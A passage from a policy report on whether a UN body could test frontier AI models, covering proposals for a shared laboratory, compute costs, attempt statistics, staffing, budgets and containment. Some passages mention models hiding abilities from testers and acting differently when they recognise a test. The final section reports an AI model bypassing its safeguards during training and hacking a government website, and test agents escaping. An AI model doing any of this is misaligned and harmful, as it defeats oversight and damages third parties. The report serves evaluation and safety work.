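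European plans are smaller and more concrete. *CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing hubs, which would develop "world-class, trustworthy AI models". Like-minded countries outside the EU could join. The European Commission has meanwhile held a competition, announced in its *Turning strategy into action* (2026), for one project to train a frontier model. The winner receives up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs them. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium plans an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official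 EU languages.

The newest plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a public-private research project that the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Details come from Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg intend to set up a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in resources for its first phase. Private partners, including the US chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering lending 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. Operations should start in the second quarter of 2027.

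EFAI is one of the model-building projects. Its researchers will work on models of the physical world, new training methods and simulation, rather than trying to copy today's chatbots. The founders haven't announced a programme for testing other developers' models.

Any of these projects would help a tester indirectly. Engineers who have trained a large model know where its weaknesses are likely to be, and they can practise on every checkpoint. For example, they could train a model to hide an ability and see whether their colleagues' tests found it. If the project published its parameters, as open-source projects usually do, a UN body could test that model without permission. But the project would still need a company's permission to examine its unreleased model, and it would be competing with that company.

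The Multinational AGI Consortium would remove this difficulty, because there would be no rival frontier models to test. But the need for an outside tester would be even greater, since a single institution would both build the world's most powerful systems and judge whether they were safe.

#### A laboratory for safety research and testing

Ho and colleagues propose four models for international institutions, including a regulatory body and a shared laboratory they call the AI Safety Project. The laboratory would bring together leading researchers and engineers to work on safety at a scale comparable to CERN's. They would have their own compute, and access to models through agreements with AI companies. It is the closest of these proposals to a UN testing capacity. A UN body could run the laboratory, second staff to it or commission tests from it. No government has founded such a laboratory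 on this plan.

Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate in physics, has proposed a public European research centre with some of the same features, in a manifesto that Italy's Democratic Party supports. Stefania Bonaldi, the party's head of innovation, says in Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi* that safety and ethics would be central to the centre's research, and that Britain and Switzerland might take part. She puts the initial cost at €700 million to €1 billion a year, which is in the same range as CERN's budget. But the centre would also serve start-ups and industry, so testing would compete with other work for money and machines.

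A safety laboratory would have less trouble persuading developers to give it access to their models than a model-building project would, because it would have no product to sell. But it would still need their agreement. Ho and colleagues include such agreements in their design, which is more realistic than assuming that money and talent will be enough to secure access.

#### Lending compute through a network

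The UN AI Advisory Body used this third meaning when it compared its capacity-development network to a "distributed-CERN" in paragraph 152. It also listed CERN among the models for running its global fund, but it did not estimate the cost of the "distributed-CERN" separately. The UN's current network of 27 centres is the closest equivalent.

The EU has a much larger plan of this type. It wants to build AI Gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission said the inspiration for them "comes from the ambition that underlies CERN" (AIwire, 2025). In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*).

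Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*, a Vietnamese summary of European press reports, says the Commission can commit only about €1 billion of its €5 billion share until member states agree on the next EU budget. The first sites could open in mid-2028. The operators would have to cover running costs by selling computing services.

These sites would be similar to CERN in cost but would otherwise have little in common with it. A commentator in the Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's schemes fall far short of what Europe needs. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the plan was normally for EU countries, so Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might be left out.

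The Gigafactories could still be useful to a UN tester. Governments that help pay for them would receive computing time in proportion to their contributions, and could pass some of it to research centres. A European government might give a UN team a few weeks on these machines to run a large open-weight model in dozens of languages. The team could not run a model whose developer had not released the parameters.

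### When a developer refuses

Suppose twenty states set up a safety laboratory with a budget as large as CERN's. It hires 200 engineers, reserves thousands of chips and builds a secure room for unreleased models. A developer in a non-member state is three weeks from releasing a new model. The laboratory asks for a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The developer declines, saying that its own government has already tested the model and that each additional tester increases the risk of a leak.

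The laboratory cannot solve this problem by spending more. Its engineers could wait for the release and test the model with its safeguards on, like any other customer, but by then the public would already have access.

The laboratory might instead train and test its own model, using similar computing power, but this would be a poor substitute for testing the developer's model. UK AISI got markedly different results from two checkpoints of the same model, so results from a model with different training data and a different developer would be even weaker evidence. The laboratory could conclude that models of about this size may be able to attack a company network, but not that the developer's model can.

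The twenty governments, unlike the laboratory, could bar the developer from selling the model in their countries until the laboratory had tested it. If they included several large markets, the developer might agree to the testing. But as with the market rule that Macron proposed, the same law could support testing by national institutes just as well. Twenty small states would have much less leverage, and might lose a useful product if the developer refused.

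The laboratory could also give developers reasons to cooperate. It might offer free tests that a developer cannot easily run itself, such as those in languages its staff don't speak, and let the developer fix serious faults before the results are published. It could publish a list of developers that had refused. Careful companies might accept these terms, and the laboratory's skill would then matter a great deal, but the least careful companies would be the most likely to decline.

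### Cost, security, rivalry and control

Critics of joint model-building object first to its cost. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) describes a report in which policymakers and economists, including the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, call for €100 billion of public money for computing. They hope it would attract €1.5 trillion in private investment, and that together the money would raise Europe's share of the world's computing power from 5% to 15% by 2030. By comparison, EFAI's €1 billion would be too little to compete at the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, adds that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and that middle-sized powers have failed for years to get near it.

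The proposals' supporters have two different replies. EFAI's founders avoid the contest by choosing research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Leicht argues that if the best models bring a decisive advantage, and if allies cannot rely on the United States for access, then a country needs its own frontier model "however high the costs". His conclusion follows if both conditions hold, but he is arguing for economic and military independence, and a government that agreed with him might still spend nothing on testing other people's models. The cost objection is much weaker against a testing laboratory, which doesn't have to pay for frontier training runs.

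Security is harder to reconcile with the CERN model. CERN benefits from a constant flow of visitors and publishes its results openly. A developer lending an unreleased model would want few people near it and would worry about staff who answered to a foreign government. Belfield replies that a joint project could be more secure than separate company projects, because it would concentrate training at sites with extensive security controls. That is plausible for a small group of allies, but a UN laboratory would have to admit people from countries that spy on one another. It could let only a small vetted team work on unreleased models and limit visitors to open-weight ones, but that would exclude countries without institutes from the most important tests.

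A joint project to build models could also add a competitor to the race it was meant to calm. Belfield thinks an allied project would be less adversarial than national or corporate ones, and wants it to absorb them eventually. But in his plan the agreements with adversaries come after the project has grown, and until then China would see a large new rival led by the United States. The Multinational AGI Consortium relies on the moratorium to address this, which would need inspectors able to detect secret training runs. A laboratory that only tested models would largely avoid this problem.

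The last difficulty is that a host government can cite national security to refuse visas, restrict exports or cut off a service. The US directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly this can happen, and Leicht notes that the government was thinking of domestic security and barely considered the effect on its allies. Proposals for a shared laboratory address this risk by spreading out the equipment, as the Advisory Body and CFG would, or by choosing a neutral site, as CERN's founders did. A treaty could also protect the laboratory's premises and staff from the host's orders.

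None of these measures would make the laboratory independent of the United States. Tiền Phong reports that the Commission has signed memoranda with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm because Europe relies on foreign chips. For testing, the developer's home government matters more than the laboratory's host country, because that government could forbid the company to share an unreleased model with a laboratory in Geneva or anywhere else abroad.

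## How much compute testing requires

Estimates for a shared AI laboratory vary widely because some proposals include training frontier models and others only testing them. Training is one enormous calculation. Testing means running the finished model, and each run takes much less compute than training, although a tester may need many runs.

Belfield's threshold for regulating a training run is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, prices an hour on an H100 at $2.50, so the run would cost roughly $175 million.

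A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model with a trillion parameters, ten attempts at UK AISI's network attack, at 100 million tokens each, would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the training run. The rule leaves out the extra computation needed for very long texts, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the total.

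### A closed model on the developer's machines

When a developer keeps a model's parameters secret, it runs the model on its own servers and the tester connects remotely. The tester usually needs only ordinary computers to run the simulated network or whatever else the model works on. Tests in which the model does AI research are an exception, because the tester has to supply chips for the model to use. One pass through RE-Bench, a set of seven such tasks, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, or $140 to $840 by Hugging Face's estimate.

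The main cost is the developer's charge for tokens, which depends on the price per token, the number of tokens used in each attempt and the number of attempts. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model. At those prices, a 100-million-token attempt would cost between $1,500 and $7,500, before any discount for text the model had already processed. A developer could waive the charge, but the tester would then depend on the developer for money as well as access.

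A mathematics test from September 2026 shows how testing costs add up. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Testing can therefore cost up to $20,400 per model (68 × $300), or $102,000 for the five models that Epoch AI tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

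The spending limit did not hold for Astra. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, metered its spending at an earlier model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the limit had cost $545 to $572. On those figures, the Astra run cost $36,000 to $38,000. Adamczewski and Bloom give roughly $20,000, presumably at the earlier model's prices. A UN body testing unreleased models would often face the same uncertainty and would need to budget extra to allow for it.

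They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and brought the number of solved problems to five. The extra runs did not follow the benchmark's rules, so the score of five out of 68 should not be compared with other models' results. But they show that the $300 limit had led to an underestimate of what Astra could do.

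By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Astra's official score of 3% was a fair measure of what $300 per problem could buy in September, but a poor guide to what a developer would achieve within two months.

### How many attempts are enough

Testers also need compute to repeat each test. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), so halving the error takes four times as many attempts. For a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points after 10 attempts and 5 points after 100.

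Ten attempts can be too few to show that one model is stronger than another. In UK AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The standard error of that 30-point difference is about 21 points, so chance alone could plausibly explain it, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it was stronger. With 100 attempts each, the same difference would be more than four times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance.

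Fewer attempts are enough if the tester only wants to know whether a model can do something. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Ten attempts are therefore reasonable for discovering a dangerous ability, but measuring it well takes closer to a hundred. At the Opus 4.1 prices, 10 attempts at the network attack would cost $15,000 to $75,000, and 100 would cost $150,000 to $750,000.

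Astra's results on the Erdős problems varied in the same way. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three. For a related set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four attempts at each. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's chances on any one problem, but the errors partly cancel out over the whole set. A tester with a single expensive task, such as taking over a network, has no other tasks to average over.

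### An open-weight model on the tester's machines

With an open-weight model, the tester supplies the hardware. The most important requirement is memory, because all the parameters have to fit on the chips at once.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight chips of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB of memory, so the parameters take up nearly 90% of it. The remaining 128 GB has to hold the model's working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of attempts running at once. A tester running long tasks in parallel would probably want a second server. The open model that Domyn's consortium plans, with more than 400 billion parameters, could fit on one server with plenty of memory left.

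The tester could also store each parameter in half a byte, which would halve the memory needed. But compression can change how a model behaves, so the test results could be misleading unless most users run the same compressed version.

Renting chips is affordable. Sixteen H100s, with 80 GB of memory each and 1,280 GB in total, would cost $960 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour, or about $13,400 for two weeks and $350,000 for a year. The $2.50 is Hugging Face's conversion rate from April 2026, not a supplier's offer, but even at double that rate a two-week test would cost less than $30,000. A tester who rents chips pays for them even when they are idle, unlike one who pays by the token, so it makes sense to have several tests ready before the rental starts.

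### Further training and a model's internals

Testers sometimes train a model further to find out what a determined user could get it to do. They supply the hardware themselves if the model is open-weight, but if it is closed, the developer has to do the training or offer it as a service.

The cost depends on the model's size and on how much the training changes. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software also stores the corrections it is making. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s, which would cost $12,000 a day at the same rate. A cheaper method trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which takes far less memory. Weakening a model's safeguards can cost almost nothing, as Qi and colleagues showed, but teaching it a new and difficult skill can take much more data and many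 more trials.

Studying a model's internals has a different main requirement, storage. If a model has 60 layers and passes 7,000 numbers from each layer to the next, recording all of them at two bytes each produces 840,000 bytes per token. A 100-million-token run would fill 84 terabytes. Researchers can save space by recording only a few layers or a sample of the tokens. The classifier they then train on the recordings is usually small and takes little compute to run.

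The tester can do all this on the servers that run the model if it is open-weight, but the recording has to happen on the developer's machines if it is closed.

### Rising costs at the frontier

Hugging Face's article collects the published costs of many evaluations, including these:

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in usage fees |
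| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixing 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |

The last of these would cost about $320,000 if the evaluators repeated every test eight times.

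The ranges are wide partly because the software around a model can matter more than the model. In one web-browsing test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while one using GPT-5 cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. A skilled team can therefore save a lot of money, and high spending does not guarantee thorough elicitation.

Testing costs seem to be rising for the newest models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, or about $430 each. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. The company had spent $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or less than $30 each. Evaluators can shorten traditional question-and-answer tests, and researchers cut one from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For tests of agents, Hugging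 Face reports savings of only two to three and a half times.

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a consistent series. While testing costs have risen, the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025). Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing at the frontier might cost millions of dollars a year. A body that waited a year could repeat many of the same tests for a fraction of the price, but by then many people could afford to use the abilities it was testing for.

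Sharing results would reduce the total cost of testing. Developers, universities and auditors often pay for nearly the same tests, then publish only a single score, which nobody else can build on. Hugging Face's article recommends publishing the full record of each run in a common format. A UN body would need no chips to request these records from every laboratory whose results it used.

### What the UK and the UN can use

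UK AISI can draw on much better public computing than any UN body has. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, as having 5,444 H100 chips. It is part of a £300 million first phase of public AI computing, and the government has promised £1 billion to expand the country's capacity twentyfold in five years. In ITPro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer*, a minister names the institute among the organisations that will benefit.

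The institute shares the machine with university researchers and companies, so the machine's total size is a poor guide to how much computing the institute gets. But testing does not need much of the machine. Each of Isambard-AI's nodes has four chips and 384 GB of chip memory, according to UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*. Three nodes, which contain about one in 450 of the machine's chips, could hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

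The UN's nearest equivalent is the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN agencies and other international organisations. UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025* (2026) reports a two-year budget of $260.1 million, four data centres, and 136 partners and clients. UNICC recovers its costs by charging those clients, so a testing team would need its own budget to use the service.

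UNICC has been planning for something close to testing. The October 2024 presentation *UNICC Supercomputing & AI Hub* (Galati, 2024) described a service that would arrange supercomputer time for UN organisations and let clients "safely evaluate AI Models' potential risks". UNICC had signed a partnership with Luxembourg in July 2024, but in May 2026 it reported that it was still exploring access to the country's supercomputers. UNICC's *AI Sandbox as a Service* offers UN agencies and member states cloud-based environments for testing and developing models, and lists supercomputing as "Coming Soon".

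The AI hardware in the UN's own data centres appears to be modest. *Building a Sovereign GenAI Stack for the United Nations with Intel and OPEA*, by Segovia, an engineer at the chip company Intel, describes running versions of Meta's Llama model with one billion and eight billion parameters in a UN data centre. The smaller one ran on ordinary processors. If both used one byte per parameter, the larger would need less than 1% of the memory of a trillion-parameter model. The UN team later added models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, but Segovia does not give their sizes. He is also promoting Intel's products, and argues that many tasks do not need expensive chips. That may be true of running an office chatbot, but it is little help for testing frontier models.

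UNICC could still be useful for storing secret test questions and results, because it says its private cloud is run by UN staff and only in its own data centres. Software is not a major obstacle. UK AISI offers a free evaluation toolkit, Inspect, and began releasing parts of its research software in June 2026. Epoch AI used Inspect to build the agent for its Erdős test.

A government could also lend the UN time on its machines. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards of up to one million chip-hours to British start-ups. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an award of that size would be worth $2.5 million and would keep 16 chips running for about seven years. Luxembourg and Spain have pledged money to UNICC's Cybersecurity Fund, which is a precedent for voluntary help of this kind. For pre-deployment testing, though, the lender would have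 to guarantee the time in advance.

### Tests the UN could and could not afford

Hugging Face claims in its article that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. This is easy to believe of a university group facing a $9,500 bill for one PaperBench evaluation, but less convincing for a body funded by many governments.

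Running one demanding test 100 times on each of ten closed models would cost a UN team $1.5 million to $7.5 million a year at Opus 4.1 prices. This is consistent with Cottier's estimate and is at most about 6% of UNICC's average annual budget. The UN AI Advisory Body's proposed global fund of $350 million to $1 billion a year could easily have paid for it. Testing open-weight models in many languages would cost much less because those tests mostly need short answers. Compute costs therefore don't rule out UN testing, provided someone gives the UN a few million dollars a year to cover them.

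A UN team could not afford to train a frontier model for comparison, which costs well over $100 million each time. It also could not match a developer's own efforts to find out what its model can do, because the developer has its own chips and can keep trying for months. The team would therefore often have to report that a model had not succeeded at a task within a stated budget.

Repeating long tasks to find rare failures is also too expensive. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. At $1,500 each, that would cost $45 million for a single model. Testing large groups of agents is expensive too. A run with a thousand agents, each using 100 million tokens, would cost at least $1.5 million. A UN body could afford a few such runs, but not enough to measure how often something goes wrong.

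## Engineers and a standing budget

A UN team might need a few million dollars a year for computing, which would be a small part of its costs. It would also need several dozen people with scarce skills, and enough steady funding to keep them between model releases.

### Who does the work

UK AISI's machine-learning staff are either research scientists, who design experiments, analyse the results and write them up, or research engineers, who build the software that runs the experiments at scale. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes a team that investigates whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The team would ideally hire engineers who have already worked with models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and most people with that experience work for AI developers.

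Cyber security specialists build the simulated networks and judge whether an attack would work outside the laboratory. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants CAISI's cyber specialists to connect what a model does in a test with the methods real attackers use, from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

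Biologists and chemists write the marking schemes for questions in their fields and must judge whether an expert-sounding answer would help someone make a weapon. For one biology post, NIST asks for at least a year of specialised research on biological AI models as well as an understanding of biosecurity, a combination few people have.

Statisticians work out how many attempts a test needs and whether a difference between two versions of a model could be due to chance, as it could for Mythos Preview.

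Secure-systems staff protect unreleased models and keep test agents away from the outside world. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* lists their tasks, including isolating test environments, managing passwords and encryption keys, checking that nobody has tampered with the software, and planning how to respond to incidents.

Someone also has to keep these people on schedule. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, programme managers turn vague questions into projects with milestones and resolve hold-ups between teams. Their work matters a great deal when a developer supplies a model three weeks before release.

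### What existing bodies spend

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It also employs policy and operations staff and can award more than £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year.

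Most of the institute's technical job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, which includes a civil-service salary and a "technical allowance". At the highest level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The allowance lets the government compete for engineers without raising the salaries of other officials. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the civil-service salary.

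The US centre is much smaller. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's current budget at $11 million and requests $16 million more, which would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber attack. Most of the technical posts have salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. NIST expected the centre to publish 8 evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 in 2029 with the extra money, compared with 4 and 5 without it.

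*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) put the proposed total at $28 million and showed that Congress had not finished the budget. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of starting, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts its budget at $10 million. IFP, a US think tank, puts the budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year, which is close to what UK AISI receives.

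The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. That total is a poor guide to how many of them can test a model, since the office also enforces the EU's AI law. The non-profit METR relies mainly on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations. It can set its own salaries, but it has to keep raising money.

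### UN pay and hiring rules

The UN Secretariat and most UN agencies share one salary scale, on which specialists hold Professional grades P-1 to P-5. They receive a base salary, which is the same worldwide, and a post adjustment, a percentage that depends on the local cost of living. The UN deducts its own levy, called staff assessment, and most countries do not tax what remains. The United States taxes its citizens on their UN pay, but the UN reimburses them.

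Under a rule dating from the League of Nations, international pay should be high enough to attract people from the best-paid national civil service. The UN uses the US federal service for comparison and aims to keep net pay in New York 10% to 20% above that of similar officials in Washington. A UN evaluator should therefore earn somewhat more than a typical US official doing similar work. That may still not be enough to attract evaluators, because NIST has special authority to hire cyber specialists quickly on the grounds of a "severe shortage of candidates".

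UN rules allow an organisation to pay experts in highly specialised fields a recruitment incentive of up to 25% of base salary. For an engineer at P-4, the grade for experienced specialists, this would be about $21,000 a year. A larger allowance, like UK AISI's, would need the General Assembly's approval. Other agencies might object, since their doctors and engineers could ask for the same.

The UN Charter makes competence the main consideration in hiring but also asks for staff from as many countries as possible. For many of the posts that assessed contributions pay for, the Secretariat sets a target range for the number of staff from each member state. In recent years, both the United States and China have had fewer staff in these posts than their ranges allow, so managers have a reason to hire from the two countries with the most frontier engineers. Developing countries would still expect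 a fair share of the jobs, but they have few experienced evaluators, so the UN would have to train some of its staff.

Slow hiring is a bigger problem than geography. The Secretariat aims to choose a candidate within 120 days of advertising a post, but often takes longer. An engineer with an offer from a developer is unlikely to wait that long. A testing team would need permission to keep a list of approved candidates and hire from it without advertising each post.

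UK AISI also restricts some jobs by length of residence. It can recruit people of many nationalities to technical jobs, but some jobs require a security clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, and the highest level of vetting usually requires ten years' residence. The UN can hire someone who has never lived in Britain or the United States, but it cannot give that person clearance to read a government's secret files on likely attackers.

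### What a 50-person team would cost

The following estimate compares a 50-person UN team in Geneva with the same team on UK AISI's pay. It assumes that everyone is a specialist, no post is vacant, and a pound is worth $1.30. The UN salaries are rounded figures for the bottom of each grade in 2025, and the British salaries are the midpoints of the advertised bands. Geneva's post adjustment changes with prices and exchange rates, so the 80% figure is an assumption.

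| | UN team in Geneva | Same team on UK AISI pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 less senior specialists | $70,000 base (P-3) | £90,000 (Level 4) |
| 20 experienced specialists | $85,000 base (P-4) | £110,000 (Level 5) |
| 10 senior specialists | $102,000 base (P-5) | £130,000 (Level 6) |
| Post adjustment | 80% of base | None |
| Total pay | $7.4 million | £5.3 million |
| Employer's other costs | $3.0 million | £1.6 million |
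| Total staff cost | $10.4 million | £6.9 million ($9.0 million) |

The other costs for the UN are an assumed 40% of pay, which covers pensions, health insurance, family allowances and moving expenses. The other costs for UK AISI are the advertised pension contribution and National Insurance (the British social security charge), at 15% of pay above £5,000 per person. The result depends on where the UN team is based. In a city with a post adjustment of 50%, the UN team would cost $8.7 million, slightly less than the British team.

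The UN team in Geneva would cost about 16% more than the British team, but its members would take home much more because they pay no national income tax. An engineer on £110,000 in London keeps about £72,000 ($94,000) after tax and National Insurance, while a UN engineer at P-4 would receive $153,000. Both amounts are before pension contributions. Geneva's high prices would offset part of the difference, but someone willing to work for UK AISI would probably not turn the UN down over money.

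Leading AI developers can pay experienced engineers several times as much as the UN can, often partly in shares. UK AISI cannot match that pay either.

Salaries are only part of a testing body's budget. Pay and benefits make up $5.1 million, or about 32%, of the $16.1 million increase that NIST requested, and much of the rest is for research contracts, equipment and services. A UN team that spent its money in the same proportions would need about $33 million a year. UK AISI's budget is up to £660,000 per technical employee, which would mean $43 million for a team of 50, although that figure includes research grants and policy work. A reasonable estimate is therefore $33 million to $43 million a year, including a few million dollars for running models.

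### Finding the money at the UN

The team would cost roughly 1% of the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly set at $3.45 billion for 2026. That is a small share, but the timing is poor. The Assembly cut nearly a fifth of the Secretariat's posts in the same budget. Member states owed the UN about $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them that the organisation could run out of cash. Fifty new and rather senior posts would compete for funding with existing jobs.

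The timing also affects who would apply. An engineer deciding whether to move a family to Geneva will want to know that the job will exist in three years. The Assembly approves the budget one year at a time, and when governments pay late, the Secretariat freezes hiring even for approved posts. UK AISI, by contrast, tells applicants that it has long-term funding commitments.

Donors could provide money outside the regular budget, and the Secretariat's national target ranges generally would not apply to the posts they funded. But to offer three-year contracts, the UN would need donors to pay all three years' costs in advance, about $100 million to $130 million. That is far more than companies and governments have been willing to give some other UN funds. If donors paid year by year, a donor government could threaten to stop after an unwelcome finding about one of its companies.

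### Can the UN hire such people?

The UN may struggle to recruit engineers of this quality, and sceptics say it never could. Other international organisations do employ technical staff on similar terms. The IAEA has nuclear engineers, inspectors and laboratory scientists on the UN salary scale. The organisation that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty employs seismologists and runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. These examples are only partly reassuring, because AI engineers are more likely than seismologists to have a company offer that would triple their pay.

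The staff of UK AISI are better evidence that some leading researchers will give up a great deal of money for work they consider important. The institute's chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and other staff came from Anthropic. They work for a government institute that rarely pays more than £145,000.

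In return, though, the institute's advertisements promise recruits access to models before release, ample compute and direct influence on how frontier AI is governed. A UN team with no access to unreleased models could offer good pay and a worthy purpose, but not the work that attracts these people. The US centre's troubles also suggest that good researchers will leave, or never apply, if they think politicians will interfere.

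The UN could use several other routes to fill gaps in the team:

- **Fixed-term appointments.** The IAEA normally limits its professional staff to seven years. This brings in people with recent experience, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and some would be looking for their next job at the companies they were testing.
- **Secondments from governments.** A national institute could lend the UN an experienced evaluator within weeks. But that person's career would still depend on the home government, and a Chinese developer would hardly trust a tester on loan from Washington, or an American one a tester from Beijing.
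- **Fellowships.** One- or two-year posts would suit researchers who want to try the work, and would train people from countries without an institute. A fellow who stays for a year might take part in only a few major tests, however, and the permanent staff would spend much of their time teaching.
- **Visiting researchers.** In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the US centre offers guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit groups as well as ordinary jobs. Visitors keep their own salaries, which saves money, but the host has less control over their time and outside interests.

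The UN has already had difficulty with secondments. In the 1990s its peacekeeping department relied heavily on military officers whom governments lent free of charge. Most came from richer countries, and developing countries complained that this gave those governments too much influence. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice to limited periods and to specialised skills that the UN lacked. AI evaluators might qualify, but a team mostly on loan from Britain and the United States would probably provoke the same complaint.

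A sensible team might have 30 permanent or long-term staff and 20 fellows and secondees. The long-term staff would handle security, statistics and the final judgement on each report, because those jobs depend most on continuity and independence. Secondees could help build tests without seeing unreleased models from a rival country's companies. The UN's salaries would probably be enough to recruit such a team, but it would find it harder to promise stable funding, quick decisions and access to the models.

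### When a test escapes

In 2026, several tests of AI agents reached outside organisations by mistake. An OpenAI model also bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British government has since set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

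A testing body therefore needs people who know how to contain an agent. They would put the simulated network on machines with no route to the internet, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. They would use passwords that work nowhere else, monitor the agent's traffic as it runs, and be able to stop every copy at once. They would also need to know whom to call if something got out. These precautions are hardest to take when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the link to those servers is a way out of the test network.

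Even a careful team can make a mistake that someone has to pay for. Suppose an agent in a UN test breaks into a real hospital's computers and the hospital has to cancel operations for two days. If a private company had run the test, the hospital could sue it. But a 1946 convention makes the UN immune from lawsuits in national courts unless it waives that immunity. The convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, but in practice victims may have little power to make it do so.

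UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld its immunity. The UN later apologised and promised $400 million for treatment, prevention and support for the victims, but it raised only a small part of the money. A hospital damaged by a UN test would have good reason to fear that it would not be compensated either.

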